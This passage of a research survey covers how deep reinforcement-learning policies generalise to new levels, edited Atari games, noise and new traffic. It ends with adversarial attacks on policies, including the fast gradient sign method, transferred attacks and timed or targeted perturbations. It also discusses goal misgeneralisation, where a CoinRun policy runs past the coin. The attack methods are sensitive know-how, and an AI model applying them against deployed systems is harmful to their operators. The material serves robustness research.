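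Larger networks also generalised better, even though one might expect them to memorise more. Cobbe and colleagues widened a standard image-processing network by factors of two and four, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16, and trained each version on 500 levels. The wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, with larger gains in some games than in others. A smaller network, of a design common in Atari research, almost completely failed to learn.

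### Apparent skill on a fixed sequence

Atari policies play the same game from the same start in every episode. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this by putting Procgen's easy levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, the policy moved to the next level whenever it completed one, and the episode ended at its first failure. The policy could in principle reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth.

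In most games, the policies became competent on the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like real progress. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order of the levels and changed nothing else, returns collapsed. They concluded that the policies had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general. A high score on a game with fixed levels is therefore weak evidence of general skill at that game, even after hundreds of millions of training steps.

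### What counts as a good score

A policy's return on new levels means little unless we know what random actions would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games and compared its return on 100 new levels with the return from random actions. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard length, so the scores understate what PPO can achieve.

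Keshari also compared two ways of running the same trained network, either drawing each action according to the network's probabilities or always taking the most probable one. The table shows five of the games. Its last column lists approximate scores from Cobbe and colleagues for policies trained without seeing the screen. The test conditions differed, so these scores allow only a rough comparison.

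| Game | Random actions | Trained policy, actions drawn by probability | Trained policy, most probable action | Policy trained without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 2.5 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −1.5 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.5 |

In StarPilot and FruitBot, the trained policies clearly have skills that work on new levels. The CoinRun result is weaker evidence of such skills because, although it is better than the result for random actions, a policy can score about 5 out of 10 without seeing the level at all. In Heist, the trained policy does no better than chance on new levels. When Keshari extended training to 25 million steps, the return on Heist's training levels rose to 6.94, against 3.54 for random actions, but the return on new levels did not change.

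The Miner policy scores five times as much as random play when it samples its actions from its probabilities, but only half as much as random play when it always takes the most probable action. Keshari suggests that a policy without randomness can repeat the same failing actions forever, where random moves would eventually get it out. The clothing classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained failed in the same way. Keshari did not test this explanation directly but did rule out a simpler one, based on the fact that several Procgen actions have the same effect. If the probability of moving left is split among three actions, for instance, the policy may choose a different move even though left is more probable overall. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the scores on Miner or Heist above those of random play.

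These choices affect how comparable published results are. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, eleven of which test policies on new levels. For policies of this type, all eleven sample actions from the policy's probabilities, but nine don't set this explicitly in the test code. In six, the reported test score is a running average over successive versions of the policy during training, not the score of the finished policy.

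### Better results from the same number of levels

Other methods also improve performance on new levels without generating more training levels. LEEP, from Ghosh and colleagues, and the averaged students of Weltevrede and colleagues both combine several policies. These policies may have learned different accidental features of the training levels, so combining them reduces the influence of those features on the chosen action.

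*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) applies a penalty that steers a single network towards simpler functions. With 500 hard Procgen levels for training, the penalty improved final performance on new levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper.

Another option is to choose the training situations more carefully. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a drone-racing policy trained on many different tracks in parallel, with a mechanism that adapted when to switch tracks. The policy flew unseen tracks at high speed, in simulation and on a real drone, without further training.

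### Training on millions of tasks

The levels of a Procgen game all have the same goal, but tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment from DeepMind, also differ in their goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The policy receives a description of its goal along with its view of the world, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is met.

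Most random tasks would be too easy or too hard to teach the policy anything, so the training program kept only those that the current policy had not yet mastered but did better on than random actions. Training ran through five generations, and each new generation started by imitating the best policy from the previous one. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each policy in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

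Stooke and colleagues tested the final policy on 11,746 tasks: 1,678 new pairings of world and game, each with seven different sets of co-players. It earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, because the policy only had to meet the goal on one step out of 900. A stricter measure is its score relative to the best combination of policies that DeepMind had trained so far. By that measure, its median score was 112 per cent, and it scored at least 82 per cent in nine-tenths of the tasks. These scores do not show how close the policy came to perfect play, because the reference was DeepMind's own earlier work.

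The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Many were tasks that the training generator could not produce or was very unlikely to produce. The policy met its goal on an average of 585 of the 900 steps, which is at least 65 per cent of the best possible return. In one task, the policy had to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. A fourth-generation policy kept lifting and dropping the ball, and earned reward only while the ball was in the air. The fifth-generation policy threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

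These results depended on how the training tasks were selected as well as on their breadth. In a separate comparison, with two other parts of the method already removed, switching off this selection reduced the score on the hardest tenth of the tasks by about 65 per cent.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, tests whether more training tasks help. Its policy, AdA, trained in a version of XLand with added rules, some of them hidden, for what happens when certain objects touch. One pool of training tasks combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and another combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Networks of the same size scored higher on 1,000 new tasks when they had trained on the larger pool. The gain was bigger for the larger of two network sizes, and clearest on the tasks where the policies did worst.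 Training on 200 million tasks therefore still left room for improvement in a world where rules and goals also vary, whereas 10,000 levels were enough to close the gap between scores on training levels and new ones in a Procgen game.

AdA also has a memory that carries over between attempts at the same task. Its weights stay fixed, so it can store what it learns about a new task only in that memory. On more than 80 per cent of the new tasks, AdA did better with several attempts than with one. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. This agrees with the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, in which the best policy for an uncertain situation generally needs memory. Preparing for repeated attempts did not make the first attempt worse. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved from attempt to attempt about as quickly as human players.

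*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-dimensional physics simulator, giving up three-dimensional worlds for a much wider range of bodies and machines. Every task has the same goal, to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The policy controls whatever motors and thrusters the scene contains, so a task may involve a walking robot, a lunar lander or a pinball table. The researchers generated tens of millions of random scenes and trained a separate policy for 5 billion steps on each of three scene sizes, concentrating on scenes that the policy solved about half the time.

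Matthews and colleagues tested these policies on 74 hand-designed scenes. The policy for small scenes solved most of its test set without training on those scenes. The one for medium scenes solved some, and the one for large scenes improved only slowly and unevenly. In one large scene, a car must first back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. A policy trained on this scene alone for a billion steps never reached the target. The general policy, which had not trained on the scene, succeeded in about 5 per cent of its attempts, and a little further training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this is exceptional and happened in only 2 of the 74 scenes.

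At first, performance in Kinetix levelled off before 10 billion training steps and then began to fall. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, traced the problem to how PPO learns. Each update relies on a sample of recent play. If the policy changes a lot in response to a small and noisy sample, it keeps overshooting a good solution instead of settling on it. They ran more than a million scenes in parallel, 512 times as many as before, which made each sample larger and the changes smaller. Performance then kept rising for a trillion steps. Part of the apparent limit on broad training therefore came from a fault in the training procedure. However, they measured performance on random scenes from the training generator, so their result does not show how much the extra training helps on other kinds of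 scene.

### Levels from a different generator

That restriction applies to most of the experiments described so far. Training and test levels from the same generator share every regularity built into it. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right in both, so the test cannot distinguish a policy that looks for the coin from one that runs to the right. The difference emerged only when researchers moved the coin. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that combine random generation with features the tester can set directly.

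Hand-made test levels partly address this problem. The generator could in principle produce any of the 74 Kinetix scenes, even if only rarely. Some of DeepMind's hand-made tasks lie further from the training distribution. AdA could not solve one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. Human players solved it.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, measured the effect of changing the generator itself. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a goal using a laser scanner. Four programs generated the maps, each producing a different kind. Sparse maps are open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes have narrow corridors and dead ends, and graph maps have passages that meet at irregular angles. The fourth program assembles tiles into warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and obstacle fields. Four policies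 each trained on a different kind of map, and a fifth trained on all four in equal proportion. Each policy trained for 100 million steps and was then tested on 1,000 new maps of each kind. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three repetitions of the training. The last column gives each policy's average on the kinds of map it had not trained on.

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiles | Average on unfamiliar kinds |
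|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 64.0 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | – |

The policy in the first row succeeds on 99.5 per cent of new maps from its own generator, so it would pass any test of the Procgen type. In mazes, however, it drives straight at the goal and hits a wall in 96.7 per cent of runs. The maze policy has trouble in open spaces because it has learned to rely on nearby walls when driving. Without them, it can overshoot the goal and circle it until time runs out.

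The policy trained on all four kinds of map did about as well on each kind as the policy trained on that kind alone, with only a quarter as much practice on it. The policy trained on maps from the tile generator, which produces the widest range of layouts, did best on unfamiliar kinds of map. This second result is evidence that varied training helps outside the training distribution, but it rests on only four generators, and the labyrinths among the tile maps partly resemble the mazes. The 91.5 per cent average of the policy trained on all four kinds doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds, because all its test maps came from generators it had trained on.

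Some of the failures in mazes had little to do with the choice of training maps. In a second experiment, which again used all four kinds of map, Jestel and colleagues gave the policy directions from a conventional route planner, and its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3 to 98.8 per cent. Giving the policy a memory instead of directions raised it to 81.0 per cent. On a real robot, the policy trained on all four kinds of map crossed a room full of tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had been in its training. In a maze-like course, it drove into a dead end, came back out and drove in again. A policy with memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another and then drove to the goal.

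## Tests that change one thing in a familiar environment

A newly generated level differs from the training levels in many ways at once, so a policy's failure there rarely shows what went wrong. Researchers can learn more by keeping the training environment and changing one feature. If the score collapses, the policy depended on that feature. Such tests have shown that policies with expert-level scores often rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but have no necessary link to the task.

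A drop in score is evidence of a flaw in the policy only if the edit doesn't make the game harder, since a harder game would lower any player's score. Researchers check this by training a new policy on the edited game or asking people to play it.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle therefore stays close to the height of the ball, and a policy can estimate the ball's height from the paddle. Using either the ball or the paddle as a cue leads to the same reward in training, so training doesn't favor policies that use the ball.

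An earlier paper by Quentin Delfosse and others found that policies do use the opponent's paddle, and that their scores fall when the opponent is invisible or behaves differently. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing the game so that the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. The game's source code is not public, so their program overwrites the console's memory, resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position whenever the ball moves towards the agent. The ball still obeys the same rules.

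A PPO policy trained on ordinary Pong won that game by an average of 16.0 points but lost an edited version by 12.6. A player choosing random actions lost the edited version by 20.1. A second PPO policy, trained on the edited version from the start, won it by 18.1. This kind of network can therefore learn to play the edited version, and the first policy failed because of what it had learned from the ordinary game.

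Inspecting the network would not have revealed the problem. Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, marked the ball and both paddles, the same objects a competent player would watch. The maps show that an object affects the decision, but not how the network uses it.

The lower score does not prove that the policy steers by the opponent's paddle alone, because a paddle far from the ball is unusual for a policy trained on ordinary Pong and could disturb the network in other ways. A more direct test would freeze the opponent's paddle at various heights and check whether the policy moves its own paddle to match.

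### Edits to 17 Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to 17 Atari games. They tested six deep RL algorithms: DQN, three variants of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The policies had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and each played 30 episodes of every version without further training. The paper's main text gives the number of edits as 30, but its full list contains 32.

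Most of the edits should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, one edit stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey, an edit removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. Other edits recolour objects or move them by a few pixels. The table shows scores before and after eight of the edits, and the scores of people who played the same versions.

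| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
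| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Asterix, played as Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

Every algorithm lost a large part of its average score. IMPALA handled the edits best of the six, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. Its average over all the edits stayed above human level, defined as the scores of professional game testers on the original games because no experts played the edited ones. IMPALA also started from very high scores. In Breakout, it lost three-quarters of its score and still had more than seven times as many points as the people in the study.

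It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues point to its larger network in one part of the paper and to its training method in another, but they did not test the two separately. Their appendix also describes an IMPALA-style network for the PPO policies, yet those policies lost much more performance.

The damage varied a lot between edits. Colouring all the blocks in Breakout red did not hurt PPO, which scored 413 compared with 391 in the original game, but colouring the paddle and ball red cut its score to 4. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but left PPO's about the same. In River Raid, changing the colours reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 earned by random actions.

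Some of the colour results may have a simpler cause than a shortcut. The policies receive small grey images, whereas people saw the games in colour. A red boxer that stands out to a person can be nearly the same shade of grey as the floor. The policy would then fail because it could hardly distinguish its own player from the floor.

### How people coped with the edits

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one edited version of each. Each participant practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the edited version for 15 minutes. The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere it gives the number of participants as 134, with at least eight for each game.

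People improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the edit replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player. All the deep agents tested on that edit scored zero, but it is doubtful that the edit makes the game simpler. People also did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants were tired or had learned safe routes through the old maze that did not work in the new one. The second explanation would make the human failure similar to the agents', although the agents lost a much larger share of their scores.

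Blüml and colleagues conclude from these results that deep RL agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and that a human-level score does not imply human-like reasoning. The human comparison is good evidence that most of the edits did not make the games harder for people, but it is weaker evidence about how the agents reason, because the people had several advantages.

People could learn during the 15 minutes, whereas the policies' weights were frozen. Fifteen minutes of Atari is about 54,000 frames, less than 0.03 per cent of each policy's training frames, so a policy that kept learning would probably have improved little. That would be evidence that people learn faster, not that policies rely on shortcuts. People's scores on their first attempts at the edited games would have been a closer comparison.

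People also knew things that no policy could have learned from the game, such as that a stationary car is easy to walk around and that a mother wants to reach her child. Each participant read a description of the game and its objective, and the sample page in the paper includes the sentence "All cars are stopped," which describes the edit.

The human players all tried the edited version last, after up to half an hour of practice. Blüml and colleagues describe no group that played the original game again at that point, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Beginners also had much more room to improve than a policy that already scored 99 points in Boxing, where 100 is a knockout. The percentage changes also don't show how well people and policies played. In the edited Pong, DQN and PPO lost by about 15 points, only slightly more than people, who lost by 12.

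### Training on the edited game as a control

Training new policies from scratch avoids most of these problems, because it compares two policies of the same kind. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million frames on the original games and, separately, on the edited ones. The table gives five of their results in addition to Pong.

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the edit | Trained and tested on the edit |
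|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, barrels removed | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, PPO can learn the edited game about as well as the original, so the lower scores in the middle column come from what the policy learned in training. The Ms. Pac-Man policy, for instance, seems to have learned routes through one maze instead of a general way to navigate. An edit can produce these results without making the game simpler. One-armed boxing was harder for people, whose average score fell from 0.6 to −12.8, but a policy trained on it from scratch still did well.

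In the last two rows, even a policy trained on the edited game scored zero, so the zero in the middle column does not prove that the original policy used a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO had never received a reward for reaching the end of these levels. In the original Kangaroo, a policy can earn points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, it would have to climb most of the way to the joey, or find fruit, before it received any reward. Removing the monkeys can therefore make the game harder to learn by trial and error, even though it makes the game safer for a player who already knows where to go.

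### Agents that receive a list of objects

One possible remedy is to give the policy information about the objects in the scene instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Some received simplified images that mark only the objects, and others received the objects' positions and types as numbers. One design, SCoBots, converts this information into human-readable concepts and uses a decision tree to choose actions.

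Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as expected for those whose input contains only positions and types. SCoBots lost the least of all the agents tested, about 20 per cent of its normalised score overall, and less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games in the human comparison. Edits to the gameplay still caused large losses for all the object-centred agents on most games. An agent given the exact position of the opponent's paddle can still learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball.

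### The coin at the end of the level

The policies in edited Pong and Boxing stopped playing well. A policy can also keep its skill but use it for something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), uses the Procgen game CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin. The policy still travelled through the level competently, but it ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

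More training levels of the same kind would not have solved this problem, because the two goals would still have earned the same reward. Delfosse and colleagues similarly note that CoinRun's varied layouts and artwork did not prevent the failure. The training set needs some levels where the two goals earn different rewards.

An experimenter cannot tell goal misgeneralisation from a loss of competence by the return alone, because both can reduce it to zero. The experimenter has to watch what the policy does, or score it on the goal it may have learned instead. If the CoinRun policy were scored on reaching the end of the level, it would still do well after the coin had moved, whereas a policy that could no longer jump over pits would do badly by either measure. The distinction matters for safety because a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can do things that an incompetent one could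 not.

Researchers do not always define the term the same way. Delfosse and colleagues apply it to shortcut learning in RL generally, and present the Pong policy as a second example beside CoinRun. Under the narrower definition, Pong is a doubtful case. The simpler description is that the policy finds the ball by an unreliable cue and no longer returns it when the cue fails, though one could also say that the policy competently pursues the goal of lining up with the opponent's paddle.

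Kangaroo illustrates a third kind of problem, in which the reward itself may be at fault. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey, and they describe this as a mismatch with human goals. But the original game awards points for punching monkeys, so a policy that spends its time on them may be doing exactly what it was rewarded for. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was for the coin, as intended, but the policy learned something else.

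### Different changes to the same environment

Wibowo and colleagues compared results from several benchmarks and found that a policy's robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to others.

The Robust-Gymnasium benchmark adds random noise to different parts of the interaction between agent and environment. In one test, a PPO policy learned to move HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, forward and was then evaluated under noise that was absent from its training.

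| Change to the test | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | – |
| Noise of 0.10 in the observations | 901 | 84% |
| Noise of 0.15 in the observations | 616 | 89% |
| Noise of 0.10 in the actions | 3,790 | 34% |
| Noise of 0.15 in the actions | 3,072 | 47% |

The noise has the same numerical size in both cases, but an error of 0.10 in a joint's measured position is not equivalent to an error of 0.10 in the force applied to it. The figures therefore show that this policy is sensitive to both kinds of error, but not that observation errors are always worse.

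Rankings of methods also depend on what changes. RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, tested several methods of training policies to control a simulated robot hand, including PIE-G and SGQN. Under the harder changes of colour, PIE-G succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts and SGQN in 32 per cent. Under the harder changes of camera position, PIE-G succeeded in only 16 per cent and SGQN in 51 per cent. Wibowo and colleagues estimated from published graphs that both had succeeded in nearly 90 per cent of attempts in training.

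Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in their own grid world. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's success rate fell from 96 per cent over the preceding 50 episodes to an average of 80 per cent over the following 150, and PPO's fell from 73 to 46 per cent. When the agent's view shifted by one cell instead, DQN dropped to 44 per cent, while PPO averaged 76 per cent, slightly more than before the change. These averages come from five runs that varied widely, but the differences between the algorithms are large. Because the policies continued to learn after each change, the averages reflect both how well each existing policy coped and how quickly each algorithm recovered.

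### Server scaling under new traffic

The same kind of test can show whether a learned policy is worth using in place of a simple rule. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at deciding how many copies of a program to run as the number of user requests changes. Too few copies make the service slow, and too many waste money.

They built a simulator based on measurements from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers. Every 15 seconds, the policy observes measures such as processor use, response time and the number of requests. It can then add or remove up to two copies of the service, keeping the total between one and ten. The reward falls with each copy in use, and further when the service misses its targets. These are that 95 per cent of responses arrive within half a second and that fewer than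 5 per cent of requests fail.

Each policy trained for 50,000 steps on traffic that wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests per minute. Zhang, Sun and colleagues then tested it on five other traffic patterns without further training. They compared six RL algorithms with the standard Kubernetes rule, which aims to keep the processors 70 per cent busy:

new number of copies = current number × processor use / 70, rounded up.

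For example, if two copies are running at 90 per cent, the rule calculates 2 × 90/70 = 2.57 and rounds up to three. The table gives the average number of violations over five repetitions. SAC had the fewest violations overall of the RL algorithms.

| Traffic | PPO | SAC | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes (used in training) | 12.6 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular waves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
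| Steady increase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursts at random times | 13.7 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| One sudden threefold spike | 19.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 |

PPO had no violations on three patterns it had never seen, but 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on the sudden spike. Zhang, Sun and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise to extreme traffic. That is less certain because PPO also had 12.6 violations on its training traffic (first row), and its results there varied so much between repetitions that 13.7 is not a meaningful increase. SAC's results are clearer evidence of a loss under new conditions. Its violations rose from 1.9 in training to 8.1 on bursty traffic and 18.9 on the spike, though the spike result also varied widely.

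The spike reaches 240 requests per minute, which is within the training range, but traffic rises more suddenly than it did in training. The three patterns without violations also stay within that range, and they change gradually or not at all. The request rate alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a traffic pattern resembles those in training.

The rule was cheaper than PPO on all six patterns. On bursty traffic, PPO had less than half as many violations as the rule but cost 24 per cent more, which could be worthwhile for a company that loses customers when its service slows down. On the sudden spike, the rule had fewer violations than any of the six RL algorithms, although according to the paper's abstract it did worse than the best of them. The gap between the rule and PPO or SAC is small compared with the variation between repetitions.

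Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that the rule handles new kinds of traffic well because it was never trained on a particular kind. But it reacts only after the processors have become busy, so it works well for gradual changes and badly for bursts. An engineer can at least see this weakness in the formula, whereas finding a trained policy's weaknesses requires testing.

The violation counts do not match the paper's definition of a violation, which is a decision step on which the service misses its targets. A test run has only 240 steps, yet one algorithm that always ran a single copy has a count of 989. The counts must therefore use another unit, but they still allow comparisons between controllers on the same traffic. The training was also short, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that longer training might narrow the differences between the algorithms.

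## Attacks that alter what the policy receives

An attacker with access to a policy's network can calculate a harmful change to its input, whereas Blüml and colleagues did not know in advance which colour changes to objects in Atari games would defeat a particular policy. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to attack trained RL policies with calculated changes. In four Atari games, changing each input value by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the policy's score by half or more.

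Researchers already knew how to attack image classifiers in this way, but the attacks might have worked differently on policies because an RL agent gathers its own training data by playing. Two agents that learn the same game can therefore meet different situations and come to rely on different features. Later work has made the attacks stronger by planning them over whole episodes, and has reduced what the attacker needs to know. Some attackers instead change other inputs, for example the list of available actions or, during training, the rewards.

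### The fast gradient sign method

Huang and colleagues trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C, which runs several learners in parallel. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they attacked up to three of the best policies and averaged the scores over ten episodes. Each policy received the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values between 0 and 1.

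Their attack, the *fast gradient sign method*, came from research on image classifiers. It uses a loss J that is low when the network strongly favours the action it currently prefers. The gradient of J shows, for each input value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by the full budget ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

This takes one gradient calculation per frame and no search. DQN needs an extra step because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted these estimates into probabilities when they calculated the attack.

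A simple model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose that a policy's score for an action is a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs, and that every weight is either +m or −m. An attacker who raises the inputs with positive weights by 0.001 and lowers the others by 0.001 shifts the score by 28,224 × 0.001 × m, or about 28.2m. Changing one pixel value from black to white shifts it by only m. If the 0.001 changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel, and the typical shift is √28,224 × 0.001 × m, or about 0.17m. The attacker's change therefore shifts the score about 168 times as much as random noise of the same size.

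Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave like a weighted sum of their inputs across surprisingly large regions of the input space. A policy can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image, which has 256 levels, so rounding the altered frame to whole levels restores the original. The change is too small for a person to see or for a screen to display to a camera. The attacker has to change the numbers after the program has converted the image to decimals.

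Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change, 28.2, on a few pixels. That is enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. People can see such changes, but they lowered the scores most. In one Pong frame, the most harmful change added a fake ball below the real one.

### Attacks prepared on a different network

An attacker who cannot see the victim's weights can train a substitute policy on the same game, use it to calculate the changes, and apply them to the victim's inputs. The attack *transfers* if it still works on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this with substitutes trained by the same algorithm from a different random start and with substitutes trained by a different algorithm.

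The attacks did the most harm with full access to the victim, less with a substitute trained by the same algorithm, and the least with a substitute trained by a different algorithm. Even this last kind lowered scores substantially in most games, especially when larger changes were allowed. Changes concentrated on a few pixels transferred best, and for most games and algorithms they did nearly as much harm through a substitute as with full access. This is probably because changing a few pixels can create a fake ball, which misleads any policy that responds to the ball, whereas faint noise exploits the details of one network.

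Keeping a policy's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence. The attacker in these tests still needed a copy of the game to train on. Atari games are easy to obtain, but an equivalent training environment for an industrial robot may not be.

### Choosing the moment and the destination

The fast gradient sign method treats each frame separately, although many frames in a game hardly matter. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed an attack that waits for the important ones. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ choices of which steps to attack, far too many to try, so they used the policy's own confidence as a guide:

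c(s) = probability of the most preferred action − probability of the least preferred action.

In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when the policy must move at once to reach it. The attacker alters a frame only when c exceeds a threshold, and does so to push the policy towards its lowest-ranked action. In one episode, altering the frame at step 84 made the policy move down instead of up and miss the ball. Altering the frame at step 25 did not affect the reward.

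Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C policies on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them, and would leave fewer altered frames for a defender to find.

Their other attack steers the victim to a state the attacker has chosen. A network predicts future frames from a sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for a sequence that ends near the target. The attacker then alters the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the plan, and plans again from wherever the victim ends up. With targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. An attack counted as successful if the final frame was close to the target frame pixel by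 pixel, but the game may not always have been in an equivalent state.

Harmful behaviour is awkward to describe with a specific frame. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead has people compare pairs of short recordings and choose the one closer to the behaviour they want. It trains a reward model on these choices and a separate policy to earn high reward from that model. The attacker learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim acts like this policy.

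Bai and colleagues illustrate the purpose of targeted attacks with a robot that collects coins. An attacker who only lowers the robot's return will keep it away from the coins, while a targeted attacker can make it walk into a bomb. Their method produced the specified behaviours in simulated robots more effectively than earlier attacks, and it does not require knowledge of the reward on which the victim was trained.

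### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide when to attack. The best attack on a fixed policy is provably the solution to an RL problem, so a more general method is to train an attacker to learn from experience when and how to alter the observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a small change to the observation. As expected from the theory, it can learn without access to the victim's weights.

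Tests of the learned attack used four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. With two of them, Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack made the robot stop, while the learned attack made it move backwards, so its return became negative.

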